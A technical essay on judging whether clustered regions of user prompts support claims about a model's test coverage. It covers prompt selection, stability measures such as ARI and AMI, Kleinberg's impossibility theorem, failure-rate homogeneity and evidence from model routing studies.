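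The benchmark suits its purpose of telling strong models apart, but it doesn't represent what users ask. Its 500 prompts come from 250 of the original 4,000 topics, and the quality filter favours technical subjects. Topics such as mathematical proofs and game development scored highly, while one about flirty texting scored low, so a model that gives bad relationship advice could still do very well.

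Some later methods don't use regions. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called facility location. For each prompt in the full collection, the researchers find the most similar prompt in the selected subset. They add up these similarities and look for the subset with the highest total. In the three-prompt example, the question about the toddler's dose is the best single choice, with a total of 0.96 + 1 + 0.28 = 2.24. Adding the poem raises the total to 2.96, whereas adding the other ibuprofen question raises it only to 2.28, so the poem is the next choice.

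This rule doesn't favor outliers, because an isolated prompt adds little to the total beyond its similarity to itself. It is closer to a measure of coverage than of diversity, with the full collection taking the place of traffic. Yao and colleagues used it to select 70 to 200 prompts from 61,498 in 35 benchmarks. The selected prompts reproduced the scores of 18 models better than subsets from twelve other methods. However, they embedded each prompt together with its correct answer or grading tests, which a team with raw traffic wouldn't have.

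When the prompts are all of one kind, selecting them by their embeddings may be no better than selecting them at random. *CoT-Core* (2026) estimated models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from a fraction of the questions. With 5% of the questions, the average error was 2.8 percentage points using k-means on the embeddings and 2.9 using random selection. With 10%, random selection did slightly better, at 1.9 against 2.0.

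### Keeping the largest unlinked subset

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, treat prompt selection as a graph problem. They link every pair of near-duplicate prompts and aim to keep the largest subset in which no two prompts are linked. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, but A and C are further apart, the method keeps A and C and drops B. Finding the largest subset can take impractically long for large graphs, so they used three approximate methods alongside an exact one. All four gave nearly the same results.

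They applied the method to four benchmarks with 446 to 1,000 prompts each and compared the ranking of 66 models on each subset with the ranking on the full benchmark. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. They set the distance threshold for a link at different percentiles of the distances between prompts:

| Threshold (percentile) | Average prompts kept, out of about 747 | Average rank correlation |
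|---|---|---|
| 10th | 70 | 0.905 |
| 20th | 118 | 0.942 |
| 50th | 245 | 0.974 |
| 80th | 429 | 0.992 |
| 95th | 593 | 0.997 |

About 16% of the 2,563 combinations of settings gave a correlation below 0.95. Nearly two-thirds of these came from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, such as to use a required format.

These figures are weaker evidence for diverse selection than they appear, because they are not compared with results from random subsets, which may well be as good. On GPQA, one of the four benchmarks, the models' scores range from 17% to 80%. A random sample of 70 questions would measure each score with a standard error of at most 6 percentage points, which is enough to put most of the models in roughly the right order.

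The description of the method also contains a contradiction. Kjorvezir and colleagues write that they link two prompts when the distance between them is *above* the threshold. An unlinked subset would then contain only prompts that are close together, which is the opposite of a diverse set. The subset sizes fit this rule, but they would also fit the intended rule if the thresholds were percentiles of similarity. The code is available only on request, so readers can't easily check which rule produced the results.

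They argue that a low correlation can be a good sign, because a benchmark with too many similar chemistry questions unfairly favors models that are good at chemistry. The concern is reasonable, but the argument makes the method hard to fault, since a high correlation counts as accuracy and a low one can count as a correction. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't be enough to support a claim about how models perform in use. If every model scored ten points higher on the subset than on the full benchmark, the ranking would be the same but every estimated failure rate would be wrong.

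### When rare and common prompts count equally

An exam-style benchmark can repeat a kind of question because it was easy to write, so removing the repeats loses little. In a sample of user traffic, the repeats show what users ask most. Suppose 90% of prompts are common requests and 10% are rare ones. Model A fails on 1% of the common requests and 20% of the rare ones, while model B fails on 4% and 8%. On real traffic, A fails 2.9% of the time and B 4.4%. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind of request, A fails 10.5% of the time and B 6%, so a team relying on that test set would choose B, even though it fails more often on real traffic.

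A team can correct for this by weighting the results by traffic share, as long as it recorded those shares before it evened out the set. After a graph-based selection, it could assign each dropped prompt to the nearest one it kept and use the counts as weights. But with two prompts per topic, as in Arena-Hard-Auto, a topic's measured failure rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which is too coarse to report.

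Selecting for diversity also keeps odd prompts and can remove important ones. A prompt with no near-duplicates belongs to every largest unlinked subset, so the method always keeps a line of random characters that someone pasted by accident. With a threshold of 0.1, the two ibuprofen questions count as near-duplicates, so the method keeps only one. If it keeps the question about adults, the set loses its only test of a toddler's dose, even though its mean pairwise distance goes up.

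## Checking whether the regions are stable

Coverage, entropy and traffic shares depend on the boundaries between regions. A team that clusters its traffic again will usually get somewhat different boundaries, as Anthropic warns about its own system. The team should measure how much a partition changes from run to run before relying on it.

### Repeating the clustering

To do this, the team changes one ingredient, builds the regions again and compares the new partition with the old one.

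| What changes | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Random seed | The algorithm stops at different solutions on the same data |
| Sample of prompts | The sample is too small to settle the boundaries |
| Encoder | The boundaries depend on what one encoder treats as similar |
| Number of regions, K | Larger K reshuffles the regions instead of dividing them |
| Month of traffic | Users' prompts have changed, or the sample is too small |

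The comparison requires the same prompts in both partitions. If the partitions come from different samples, the team can set aside a common set of prompts and assign each prompt to its nearest centre in each partition. This also works for two encoders, because the comparison uses cluster memberships, not distances.

*ChemoMAE* (2026), which clusters spectral images of historical wood, notes that the meaning of stability depends on which steps the analyst repeats. In a pipeline like Clio's, rerunning k-means on saved summaries misses any variation from the summarising model, so a full check has to regenerate the summaries too.

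Overlapping samples make the regions look more stable than they are. Two random 80% subsamples of the same data have about 80% of their prompts in common. Comparing two separate halves, which share no prompts, gives a better idea of whether another team's sample would have produced the same regions.

Assigning prompts from later traffic to the old cluster centres shows whether each region's share of traffic has changed. Clustering the later prompts from scratch shows whether the boundaries between regions have moved. If students stop sending homework in July, the shares will change, but the old boundaries may still be usable.

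### Two measures of agreement

The numbering of regions is arbitrary, so region 7 in one run may be region 31 in the next. The Rand index avoids this problem by using pairs of prompts. It is the share of pairs that are in the same region in both runs or in different regions in both.

The Rand index can be high by chance alone. Two unrelated partitions into 100 equal-sized regions agree on about 98% of pairs, because each partition separates nearly all of them. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which uses a language model to group mathematical proofs by approach, reports a Rand index of about 88% between groupings of the full set and of subsets. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the value expected by chance.

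The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance. A group of s prompts contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. Let N be the number of pairs in the whole set, A the number that the first partition puts together, B the number that the second puts together, and T the number that both do. Then

ARI = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

AB/N is the expected value of T if prompts were assigned to regions at random, with the region sizes unchanged. The index is 1 when the two partitions are identical, about 0 when they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that.

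Suppose the first run puts three dosage questions in one region and three poems in another. The second run moves one dosage question in with the poems. Then:

- N = 6 × 5/2 = 15
- A = 3 + 3 = 6
- B = 1 + 6 = 7
- T = 1 + 3 = 4, from the two dosage questions still together and the three poems
- AB/N = 42/15 = 2.8

The ARI is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The plain Rand index is 0.67, because the partitions treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike.

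Adjusted mutual information (AMI) asks how much a prompt's region in one partition reveals about its region in the other. Let p_ij be the share of prompts in region i of the first partition and region j of the second, and let p_i and p_j be the shares in each of those regions. The mutual information is

MI = Σ p_ij log(p_ij/(p_i p_j)),

and, with H_1 and H_2 as the entropies of the two partitions and E as the mutual information to expect by chance,

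AMI = (MI − E) / ((H_1 + H_2)/2 − E).

In the example, MI is 0.318, E is 0.127 and the entropies are 0.693 and 0.637, so the AMI is 0.36. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) uses the larger entropy instead of the average, which would give 0.34, so a team should state which version of AMI it used. AMI can also be negative. If the second run had paired one dosage question with one poem and put the other four prompts together, MI would be 0 and the AMI would be −0.24.

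A high ARI can hide the loss of a small region. ARI compares pairs of prompts, and the number of pairs in a region grows roughly with the square of its size, so small regions have little effect on the score. Suppose one run finds two regions of 5,000 prompts each and a third with 50 questions about insulin pumps. The next run splits the insulin questions evenly between the two large regions. The ARI between the two runs is 0.99, although the region that may matter most for safety has disappeared.

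The team should therefore also check each region separately. One way is to find the most similar region in the new run, then divide the number of prompts the two regions share by the number that are in at least one of them. This gives 0.995 for each large region and 0.005 for the insulin questions.

A finer check tests each pair of prompts. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move around theme parks, clustered 1,000 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the data, and calculated how often each pair of items shared a cluster in the runs that included both. Applied to prompts, this would show whether the two ibuprofen questions share a region in 99% of runs or in 55%.

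### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Clustering methods disagree partly because no method can have every property one might want. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered any method that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a partition. He defined three conditions:

- *Scale-invariance:* multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
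- *Richness:* for every possible partition, there are some distances for which the method returns it.
- *Consistency:* if points in the same region move closer together and points in different regions move further apart, the partition stays the same.

He proved that no method meets all three. Scale-invariance and richness already conflict with only two points. Scale-invariance requires the same answer whatever the distance between them, but richness requires the method to join the points at some distances and separate them at others.

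With three or more points, a method can meet any two of the conditions. To see why it can't meet all three, suppose it can return both a coarse partition and a finer one that divides the coarse regions:

1. Start from distances that produce the coarse partition, and shrink the distances within the fine groups almost to zero. By consistency, the method still returns the coarse partition.
2. Multiply all the distances by a large number, so that the fine groups are far apart but still tight. By scale-invariance, the method still returns the coarse partition.
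3. Consistency also requires the fine partition whenever its groups are tight enough and far enough apart, which contradicts step 2.

K-means with a fixed K lacks richness because it can only return partitions into K regions. Kleinberg showed that it also fails consistency. For example, if the prompts in a large recipe region move closer together and form two dense clumps, k-means may reduce the total squared distance by splitting that region and merging two small ones elsewhere. Clearer structure in one part of the traffic can therefore change the regions in another.

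Some later researchers object to the consistency condition because the changes it permits can create new clusters within an old one, as the recipes do. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) surveys several replies. One allows a method to divide regions after such a change and drops the requirement that it be able to return every point as its own region. Some methods meet these weaker conditions as well as scale-invariance. Another reply sets conditions for measures of clustering quality instead of for the methods.

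*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (2026) shows that a method returning a tree of nested regions can meet versions of all three conditions. This helps a team that wants to explore its traffic at several levels. But to calculate coverage, the team has to cut the tree into a single partition, and Kleinberg's theorem applies again to the combined procedure of building and cutting the tree.

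Every clustering algorithm reflects a choice about which of the theorem's conditions to give up, so a team can't defend its regions by saying that the algorithm simply found the groups in the data. The theorem doesn't show that any particular partition is bad, though.

### Why stable regions need not be real groups

Analysts often choose the K that gives the most stable regions. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the theory behind this practice. The reasoning is that the algorithm has to split a true group if K is too large, or merge groups if K is too small, and may choose different groups each time it runs.

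*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) argues that this reasoning rarely holds. It defines instability as the average disagreement between partitions built from two independent samples, where disagreement is the probability that two random points are together in one partition and apart in the other. A method is stable if this average falls to zero as the samples grow.

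They consider methods that minimise an objective, such as total squared distance in k-means, and that get arbitrarily close to the minimum with enough data. If the full distribution has a single best partition, such a method is stable. If it has several best partitions related by a symmetry, such as mirror images, the method is unstable. They conjectured that any tie for best causes instability. Ben-David, Pál and Simon later showed in *Stability of k-Means Clustering* that the number of best solutions fully determines whether k-means is stable.

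Neither result depends on whether the data contains separate groups. Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no groups, but for any K the unique best partition is K equal intervals, so k-means is stable for every K.

In another of their examples, half the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16, so the data clearly contains two groups. With K = 3, k-means has to split one group. Splitting either one is equally good, with centres at 2, 13 and 15 or at 1, 3 and 14, so the method is unstable. But if slightly more than half the points are in the upper group, splitting that group becomes the only best solution. K-means is then stable with K = 3, although the data still contains two groups.

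Real traffic is very unlikely to be perfectly symmetric, so with enough prompts k-means should be stable at almost any K, even if the prompts form a continuous cloud. High agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the regions are natural kinds of prompt. Low agreement is more informative, because it suggests that the sample is too small, that the algorithm isn't reaching the best solution, or that several partitions are almost equally good.

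These results concern very large samples. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that the gap between stability in a finite sample and true stability can't be bounded without strong assumptions about the data. They also showed that a method is stable if few points lie near the boundaries of the best partition, although the reverse doesn't always hold. A team can easily check for such points by counting the prompts that are almost as close to a second centre as to their own.

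The regions can support a coverage claim if another team would draw them in much the same way, even if they aren't natural kinds. Stability is evidence that another team would do so, but not that each region is homogeneous.

### Evidence from clustered text

Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, ran most of these checks on 30,000 short biographies from political Twitter accounts. They embedded each biography as 384 numbers and grouped them with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud. For each number of clusters from 1 to 20, they clustered the data again 100 times with a random 80% of the dimensions, 100 times with a random 80% of the biographies and 100 times with a new seed.

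Agreement with the original clusters, measured by AMI, was high in all three tests and varied little with K. It dipped at K = 3, but by less than one standard deviation. They conclude that stability gave no strong reason to reject any value of K they tried, which fits the theory of Ben-David and colleagues.

Miller and Alexander also compared the clusters at each K with those at the next, and the AMI was mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. For each cluster, they calculated the largest share of its members that came from a single cluster at the previous K. Only 8 of about 200 clusters had a share below 0.5, so the clusters mostly split as K grew and seldom recombined. However, high shares are easier to get when K is small. At K = 3, a cluster's members can come from only two previous clusters, so the largest share can't be below 0.5.

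This comparison is more useful than ARI when the clusterings have different values of K, because ARI falls when regions are split, even if no prompt crosses an existing boundary. For example, splitting each of four equal regions in half gives an ARI of only about 0.6.

The study is encouraging but limited, as its authors acknowledge, because it used one dataset, one encoder and one clustering method. Dropping a fifth of the dimensions is a much milder change than switching encoders. Each 80% sample was also part of the full dataset it was compared with, which makes agreement more likely. A team with a million varied prompts may want hundreds of regions instead of 20.

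Getting similar summary scores each time the clustering is run is weaker evidence of stable regions than finding the same prompts grouped together. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) trained embeddings of exam questions on records of which ones 112 language models answered correctly. They clustered the embeddings with k-means for K from 37 to 87, using ten seeds. The clusters' match with the exam's official subjects and their silhouette score both varied little between seeds, though the silhouette score was low throughout. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the clustering is stable.

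But two partitions can match the subjects equally well without agreeing with each other. Suppose questions a and b are on one subject and c and d are on another. The partitions {a, c}, {b, d} and {a, d}, {b, c} match the subjects equally badly, but no two questions are grouped together in both, and the ARI between the two partitions is −0.5. The *JE-IRT* scores are therefore consistent with stable regions, but confirming that the regions are stable would require comparing their memberships directly.

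Cluster memberships can be stable even when the clusters are poorly separated. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) grouped learners by their study habits and found an average ARI of 0.984 between resampled and original groupings. The silhouette score among the styles within its largest group was only about 0.2. Despite their stability, the groups didn't track how much the learners had mastered.

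Changing the clustering method can alter the clusters far more than changing the seed. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) clustered descriptions of AI agents with UMAP and HDBSCAN, then repeated both steps with four other seeds. The average adjusted Rand index (ARI) was 0.97 for descriptions that belonged to a cluster in both runs. It fell to 0.71 when unassigned descriptions were included, mostly because some descriptions were assigned to a cluster in one run but not the other. When the clusters were compared with those from k-means with 58 clusters, the ARI was 0.30. Broader categories were more stable, with 94–99% agreement across seeds and 80.5% between methods.

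Groupings made by a language model appear less stable. In *AgentGrad*, Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the same written notes into groups five times. The notes described how to correct failures in systems of several language-model agents. The ARI between runs was 0.515 for notes from a question-answering task and 0.412 for notes from a privacy task. These values are well above chance, as they point out, but far too low for a list of regions that others are meant to reproduce. The model also chose the number of groups, so part of the disagreement may come from some runs dividing the notes more finely than others.

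The unstable groups still helped improve the agents' instructions, which was their purpose. Grouping the notes by embeddings instead of with the language model changed the final scores by about half a point or less on four of five tasks and by 1.2 points on the fifth. But on the privacy task, even random groups gave 94.8, compared with 95.2 for the language model's groups, so a result may be steady across groupings only because it hardly depends on them.

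*Agentic Clustering* (2026) uses several language-model agents to group users' requests. One of its datasets includes 1,000 requests that don't fit any of the intended categories. One run put 711 of them into ordinary groups, and another put only 109 there. If these groups defined the input range, whether such a request counted as inside it would depend heavily on the run.

### Gaps that appear only on the map

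Many teams view their regions on a two-dimensional map, and some, including Li et al. and Bennion et al., cluster the map itself. A map can't preserve all the distances between embeddings. For example, four prompts can all be equally far apart in three or more dimensions, but on a flat map some pair must be at least 41% further apart than another.

UMAP, the usual method for such maps, concentrates on preserving each prompt's neighbours:

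1. It finds the nearest neighbours of each prompt, 15 by default.
2. It links each prompt to its neighbours, with strengths that depend on how their distances compare with one another.
3. It arranges the prompts on the page so that linked prompts attract each other and unlinked ones repel.

A map built from nearest-neighbour links can turn a negligible difference in distance into a wide gap. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 prompts. Every prompt is at a distance of 0.97 from the others in its own group and 1.00 from those in the other group, so its silhouette score is 0.03. All 15 of its nearest neighbours are in its own group, so no links connect the two groups. Without links to pull them together, the groups are likely to appear on the map with empty space between them.

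The width of that space has little meaning. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, note that the axes of their UMAP plot have arbitrary orientation and scale, and they calculate their diversity measures from the full embeddings. Yao, Jarvis and colleagues avoided t-SNE, an older mapping method, because it favours local clusters but distorts the overall geometry.

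Clusters on a UMAP map may be stable across seeds only because each run exaggerates the same small differences. A team that uses such clusters should calculate their silhouette scores in the original embeddings and compare the clusters with regions built without the map.

### Stable regions and a stable coverage figure

Two clustering runs can give the same coverage figure even if their regions are very different. Suppose traffic consists of four kinds of prompt, each with a 25% share, whose embeddings lie at the corners of a square. With K = 2, k-means can split the square into left and right halves or into top and bottom halves, and both solutions are equally good. If all the tests are of the bottom-left kind, coverage is 50% either way, but the top-left prompts count as covered under the first split and the bottom-right prompts under the second. The ARI between the two partitions is about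 0, and only 25% of traffic is covered both times.

Outside clustering, too, two runs can give similar totals but differ on individual items. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records for a literature review twice. The model kept 493 records in one run and 509 in the other, but its decisions differed on 94 records.

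Coverage can also change a lot when the regions barely change. In the earlier example with four regions, C_3 had 15% of traffic and exactly 100 tests. If the minimum is 100 and a new run moves one of those tests into another region, coverage drops from 95% to 80%.

The kind of stability a team needs depends on what it claims. If it says it tested questions about insulin pumps, that region has to reappear when someone clusters the traffic again, and a high overall ARI isn't enough. If it claims only that 95% of traffic has tests nearby, the boundaries may move as long as the figure stays about the same. The team could also define coverage by its published encoder and centres, but it would still need to repeat the clustering to find out whether another sample would have given a very different figure.

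The percentage of traffic covered can stay the same between clustering runs even when the covered prompts change. To check for this, a team could cluster its traffic 20 times and count the runs in which each prompt falls in a region with enough tests. In the example of the square, 25% of traffic is always covered, 50% is sometimes covered and 25% never is. If coverage is 95% in every run but only 70% of traffic is covered in all of them, 70% is the safer figure to claim.

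## Checking whether a region predicts how the model behaves

Even perfectly stable regions support a coverage claim only if they are also homogeneous, meaning that the model fails at about the same rate on all the prompts in a region. Clustering doesn't ensure this, because the model may be sensitive to differences in wording, format and language that the encoder discards. For example, a model might give the right dose when a parent asks in careful prose but not when the parent pastes in a garbled table. If both prompts fall in one region, the region's average failure rate will be too high for the prose prompt and too low for the table.

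A team can compute coverage, diversity and stability without looking at the model's replies, so all three can look good even when the regions are unrelated to failures. The team needs data on failures to find out whether a region is homogeneous.

### Spread inside a region

If the model fails 10% of the tests in a region, it might have a 10% chance of failing on every prompt, or it might always fail on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. The team can find out by running each prompt twice. In the first case, the model will fail both times on about 1% of the prompts, and in the second, on 10%.

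Let p(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x in a single run. The region's failure rate r_k is the average of p(x) over its traffic. The variance of p(x) within the region, v_k, measures how far the region is from homogeneous. If the two runs are independent,

v_k = (share of prompts in C_k on which the model fails both times) − r_k².

With r as the overall failure rate, the total variation in outcomes has three parts:

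r(1 − r) = Σ w_k (r_k − r)² + Σ w_k v_k + the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)).

Suppose half of a model's traffic is poems and half is dosage questions. The model has a 2% chance of failing on each poem. Half of the dosage questions concern adults, and the model has a 5% chance of failing on each of these. The other half concern toddlers, and the chance is 35%. The failure rate is then 20% in the dosage region and 11% overall.

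| Source of variation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between regions | 0.0081 | 8.3% |
| Differences between prompts in the same region | 0.0113 | 11.5% |
| Chance differences between replies to the same prompt | 0.0786 | 80.2% |

The regions explain only 8.3% of the variation, but even knowing p(x) for every prompt would explain only 19.8%. The regions therefore capture about 42% of the predictable variation. The spread inside the dosage region is more worrying, because p(x) typically differs from the region's 20% average by 15 percentage points (a variance of 0.0225). If the testers wrote only questions about adults, they would measure 5% instead of 20%.

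This definition is too strict for a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, because p(x) is then either 0 or 1 and no region with mixed results is homogeneous. The team can instead check whether some recognisable kind of prompt within the region, such as questions about children, has a different failure rate from the rest.

### A procedure for the test

A reasonable test has seven steps:

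1. Freeze the regions before grading any replies.
2. Draw prompts at random from traffic, run each one at least twice and grade the replies.
3. Split the prompts into an estimation set and a held-out set. Keep all of a user's prompts in the same set, so that near-copies don't appear in both.
4. Predict the chance of failure on each held-out prompt in four ways: from the overall failure rate, from its region's rate, from the rate among its nearest neighbours, and from named attributes such as language, length and type of task.
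5. Score each method by the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0.
6. Report the variance explained, which is the percentage by which each method reduces the score of the overall rate, and the spread inside each region.
7. Repeat the comparison with the team's own test prompts as the estimation set and users' prompts as the held-out set.

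The last step is closest to a coverage claim, which draws conclusions about users' prompts from results on test prompts. If named attributes predict failures as well as the regions do, the team could instead use a written list of attributes, which is easier for others to reproduce. If nearest neighbours predict failures much better than regions do, the regions are probably too coarse.

A failure rate estimated from few prompts is noisy, which makes regions look less predictive than they are. If regions have no connection with failures and each region's rate comes from 20 prompts, predictions from these rates will score about 5% worse than predictions from the overall rate. The same noise would cut a real gain of 8% to about 4%. Moving each region's estimate part of the way towards the overall rate reduces the loss.

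Many studies instead report how often a method correctly predicts success or failure, which can hide differences between regions. If two equally common regions have failure rates of 10% and 40%, the best guess for every prompt is "success". That guess is right 75% of the time, whether or not the analyst knows which region each prompt belongs to.

### Choosing a model by region

Most of the evidence in favour of regions comes from routers, which are systems that choose one of several language models to answer each prompt. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, cluster a large set of prompts with k-means and measure each model's error rate in each region on a smaller graded set. The router sends a new prompt to the model with the lowest value of

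error rate in the prompt's region + λ × cost,

where λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose model A fails on 20% of a region's prompts and costs 1 unit, while model B fails on 12% and costs 5. With λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.21 and 0.17, so the router chooses B. With λ = 0.03, they are 0.23 and 0.27, and it chooses A. A simpler version, which *Breaking the Tie* (2026) describes, ignores cost and assigns each region the model that scored best there.

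Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse this router can be than the best possible one. The bound depends on the gap between a model's chance of error on a prompt and its average error in that prompt's region. If this gap is small for every model and prompt, which is another form of the homogeneity condition, routing by region is nearly optimal.

In their experiments, the router had to choose among models that it had not seen during training, using only their error rates by region. Regions gave the best trade-off between accuracy and cost in most cases. In a harder test, Jitkrittum and colleagues built routers from prompts on Chatbot Arena and applied them to EmbedLLM, a collection of benchmark questions with graded answers from 112 models:

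| Basis for choosing a model | Area under the accuracy–cost curve | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 0.507 | 51.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.472 | 52.1% |
| Regions from text embeddings | 0.529 | 54.5% |
| Regions from seven named attributes | 0.545 | 55.8% |

A router using regions from text embeddings was 2.6 points more accurate than the overall average. A router using regions from named attributes was more accurate still, and was the only one to match the most accurate single model. For the training prompts, a language model supplied these attributes, which were yes-or-no judgments about a prompt's difficulty. Such attributes may carry over to new kinds of prompt better than topics do, although the evidence is one comparison between two datasets.

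Nearest neighbours did poorly here partly because that router could use only the small graded set. When Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 21 routing methods the same graded data in *The Routing Plateau*, nearest neighbours averaged 76.95% accuracy over five benchmarks and k-means regions averaged 76.78%. The choice of encoder may also matter little for routing, even if different encoders produce different regions. *The Avengers* (2025) tested a region-based router for small models with five encoders and found average scores between 70.28 and 70.70.

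Regions don't always help predict how a model behaves. *Doing More with Less* (2025), a survey of routing, describes a 2024 study in which k-means clusters learned from the training prompts did not generalise well to the test prompts.

### How much the routing results establish

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models, and found that several recent methods did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

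| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 48.79 |
| Best single model | 68.01 |
| Avengers (regions) | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A correct model for each prompt, whenever one exists | 91.64 |

Routing by region gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about 17% of the possible gain. This was about three-quarters of the gain from knowing which dataset each question came from. Much of the benefit may come from recognising the dataset, since embeddings contain signals specific to each one. Users' prompts don't come from named datasets, so regions may work less well on a chat assistant's traffic.

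Part of the remaining gap reflects lucky guesses. If ten models guess independently on a four-option question, at least one is right 94% of the time, but no router could predict which one. Lu and colleagues checked for luck by taking the majority result of ten replies from each model, and the best possible accuracy on one benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Taking the majority filters out luck that varies from reply to reply, but a model can also pick the right option consistently for no good reason.

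Lu and colleagues conclude that current routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and learn little about which prompts each model gets right. On 14% of the prompts in the same benchmark, at most three of the nine models answered correctly. Those prompts accounted for 65% of the routers' shortfall, because the generally strong models were often the wrong choice for them.

Li (2025) is more optimistic in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*. He found that a nearest-neighbour router matched or beat more complex ones, and argues that the same models tend to do best on similar prompts. But we would expect the same result if none of the routers predicted individual prompts well, which is what Lu and colleagues found. Li's result shows that complex routers add little, but not how well neighbours predict failures.

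Good routing is also weaker evidence of homogeneity than it seems, because a router only has to rank the models correctly. Suppose a region contains equal numbers of questions about adult and toddler doses. Model A fails on 5% of the adult questions and 35% of the toddler questions, while model B fails on 10% and 45%. A router that uses the region's average will always choose A, which is the right choice for both kinds of question, even though A's average failure rate of 20% is far from its rate on either kind.

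Poor routing results also don't show whether regions predict failures. If every model fails on half the prompts in one region and 2% in another, the regions predict failures well, but using them to choose between models doesn't reduce failures. A team that wants to know whether its regions predict failures should therefore measure its own model's failure rate in each region.

Yao and colleagues, whose *JE-IRT* learns embeddings of exam questions from models' right and wrong answers, made a more direct comparison. They predicted whether each of 112 models would answer each question correctly:

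| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Most common result overall | 63.40% |
| Most common result for the model | 63.59% |
| Most common result for the benchmark | 71.09% |
| Nearest neighbours in ordinary text embeddings | 71.52% |
| EmbedLLM's learned model embeddings | 74.09% |

Knowing which of ten benchmarks a question came from raised the figure by nearly eight points, and adding ordinary text embeddings raised it by less than half a point more. The comparison did not include k-means regions, but they would probably have done about as well as nearest neighbours, since the two gave similar results in routing. Regions built from ordinary embeddings may add little for a team that has good named attributes.

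These studies all measured the quality of answers, mostly on exam-style questions. None tested whether a region's average predicts safety failures, such as helping with a harmful request.

### When the users change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies whether models give worse answers when users' prompts differ from those in the models' training data. Its framework, LENS, divides the English opening prompts in WildChat by date, location and user group. It groups users by when they started using the service and how often they wrote.

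In each of 192 settings, they fine-tuned a small open model on prompts and replies from one part of the data and tested it on prompts from another. They compared it with a copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on data that included the part from which the test prompts came. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was better. They repeated this with three base models and measured the difference between training and test prompts with MAUVE, which is 1 when two distributions match:

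| What differed | Average MAUVE | Losses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples of WildChat had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three kinds of division produced real differences. Seegmiller and Preum summarise the results as a 73% average loss, which is the share of comparisons that the model with mismatched training lost, not a drop in its accuracy. A model that is slightly worse on every prompt could lose nearly all its comparisons.

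The link between embedding distance and performance is inconsistent. When training and test prompts came from different dates, both the measured shift and the loss rate rose with the time between them. But differences in user group produced the smallest shift of the three kinds of difference, and twice the loss rate of differences in date. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and tested on prompts from California lost 77% of comparisons at a MAUVE of 0.54, while the average loss rate for dates was 44% at the same MAUVE. A team therefore can't tell from the distance between two sets of prompts how much worse the model will do.

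The near-total losses between user groups need replication, because the two models differed only in their fine-tuning prompts and it is surprising that this left one with almost no wins. Frequent users often sent variations on a template, so some comparison models may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts, but this probably doesn't explain losses of similar size across all the groups. LENS also compares training data with use, whereas a coverage claim compares tests with use. LENS is therefore evidence that differences between user groups matter, but only indirect evidence that regions can predict failures.

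### The same request in different words

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, changed the style of test questions but kept the content the same. They created 1,200 short character descriptions, or personas, by combining 100 base descriptions with attributes such as age, education and native language. A language model then rewrote the prompts of three benchmarks as each persona might have written them. They instructed the model to keep all the information, and a further check removed rewrites from which the answer no longer followed. They then ran ten models on the remaining prompts.

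They report that the best and worst personas differ by an average of 20 percentage points on questions about a conversation, 11 on common-sense questions and 28 on programming tasks. These figures are probably relative differences rather than percentage points. For example, one model's accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.12, which is six percentage points but a third of the original score. Its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

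The models often did badly on the same styles. Fourteen personas were among the worst for at least six of the ten models on all three benchmarks, and nine of these were described as "less than high school-educated". The texts for the personas with the worst results had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty, while those for the personas with the best results were more academic and technical.

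Regions based on topic would probably miss much of this variation. Rewrites of the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with about 0 for rewrites of unrelated prompts. An encoder would therefore tend to group the versions of a question together, even though the model's accuracy differs between them. If the team's testers all write like graduates, their results may overstate the model's accuracy, even in a region with hundreds of tests.

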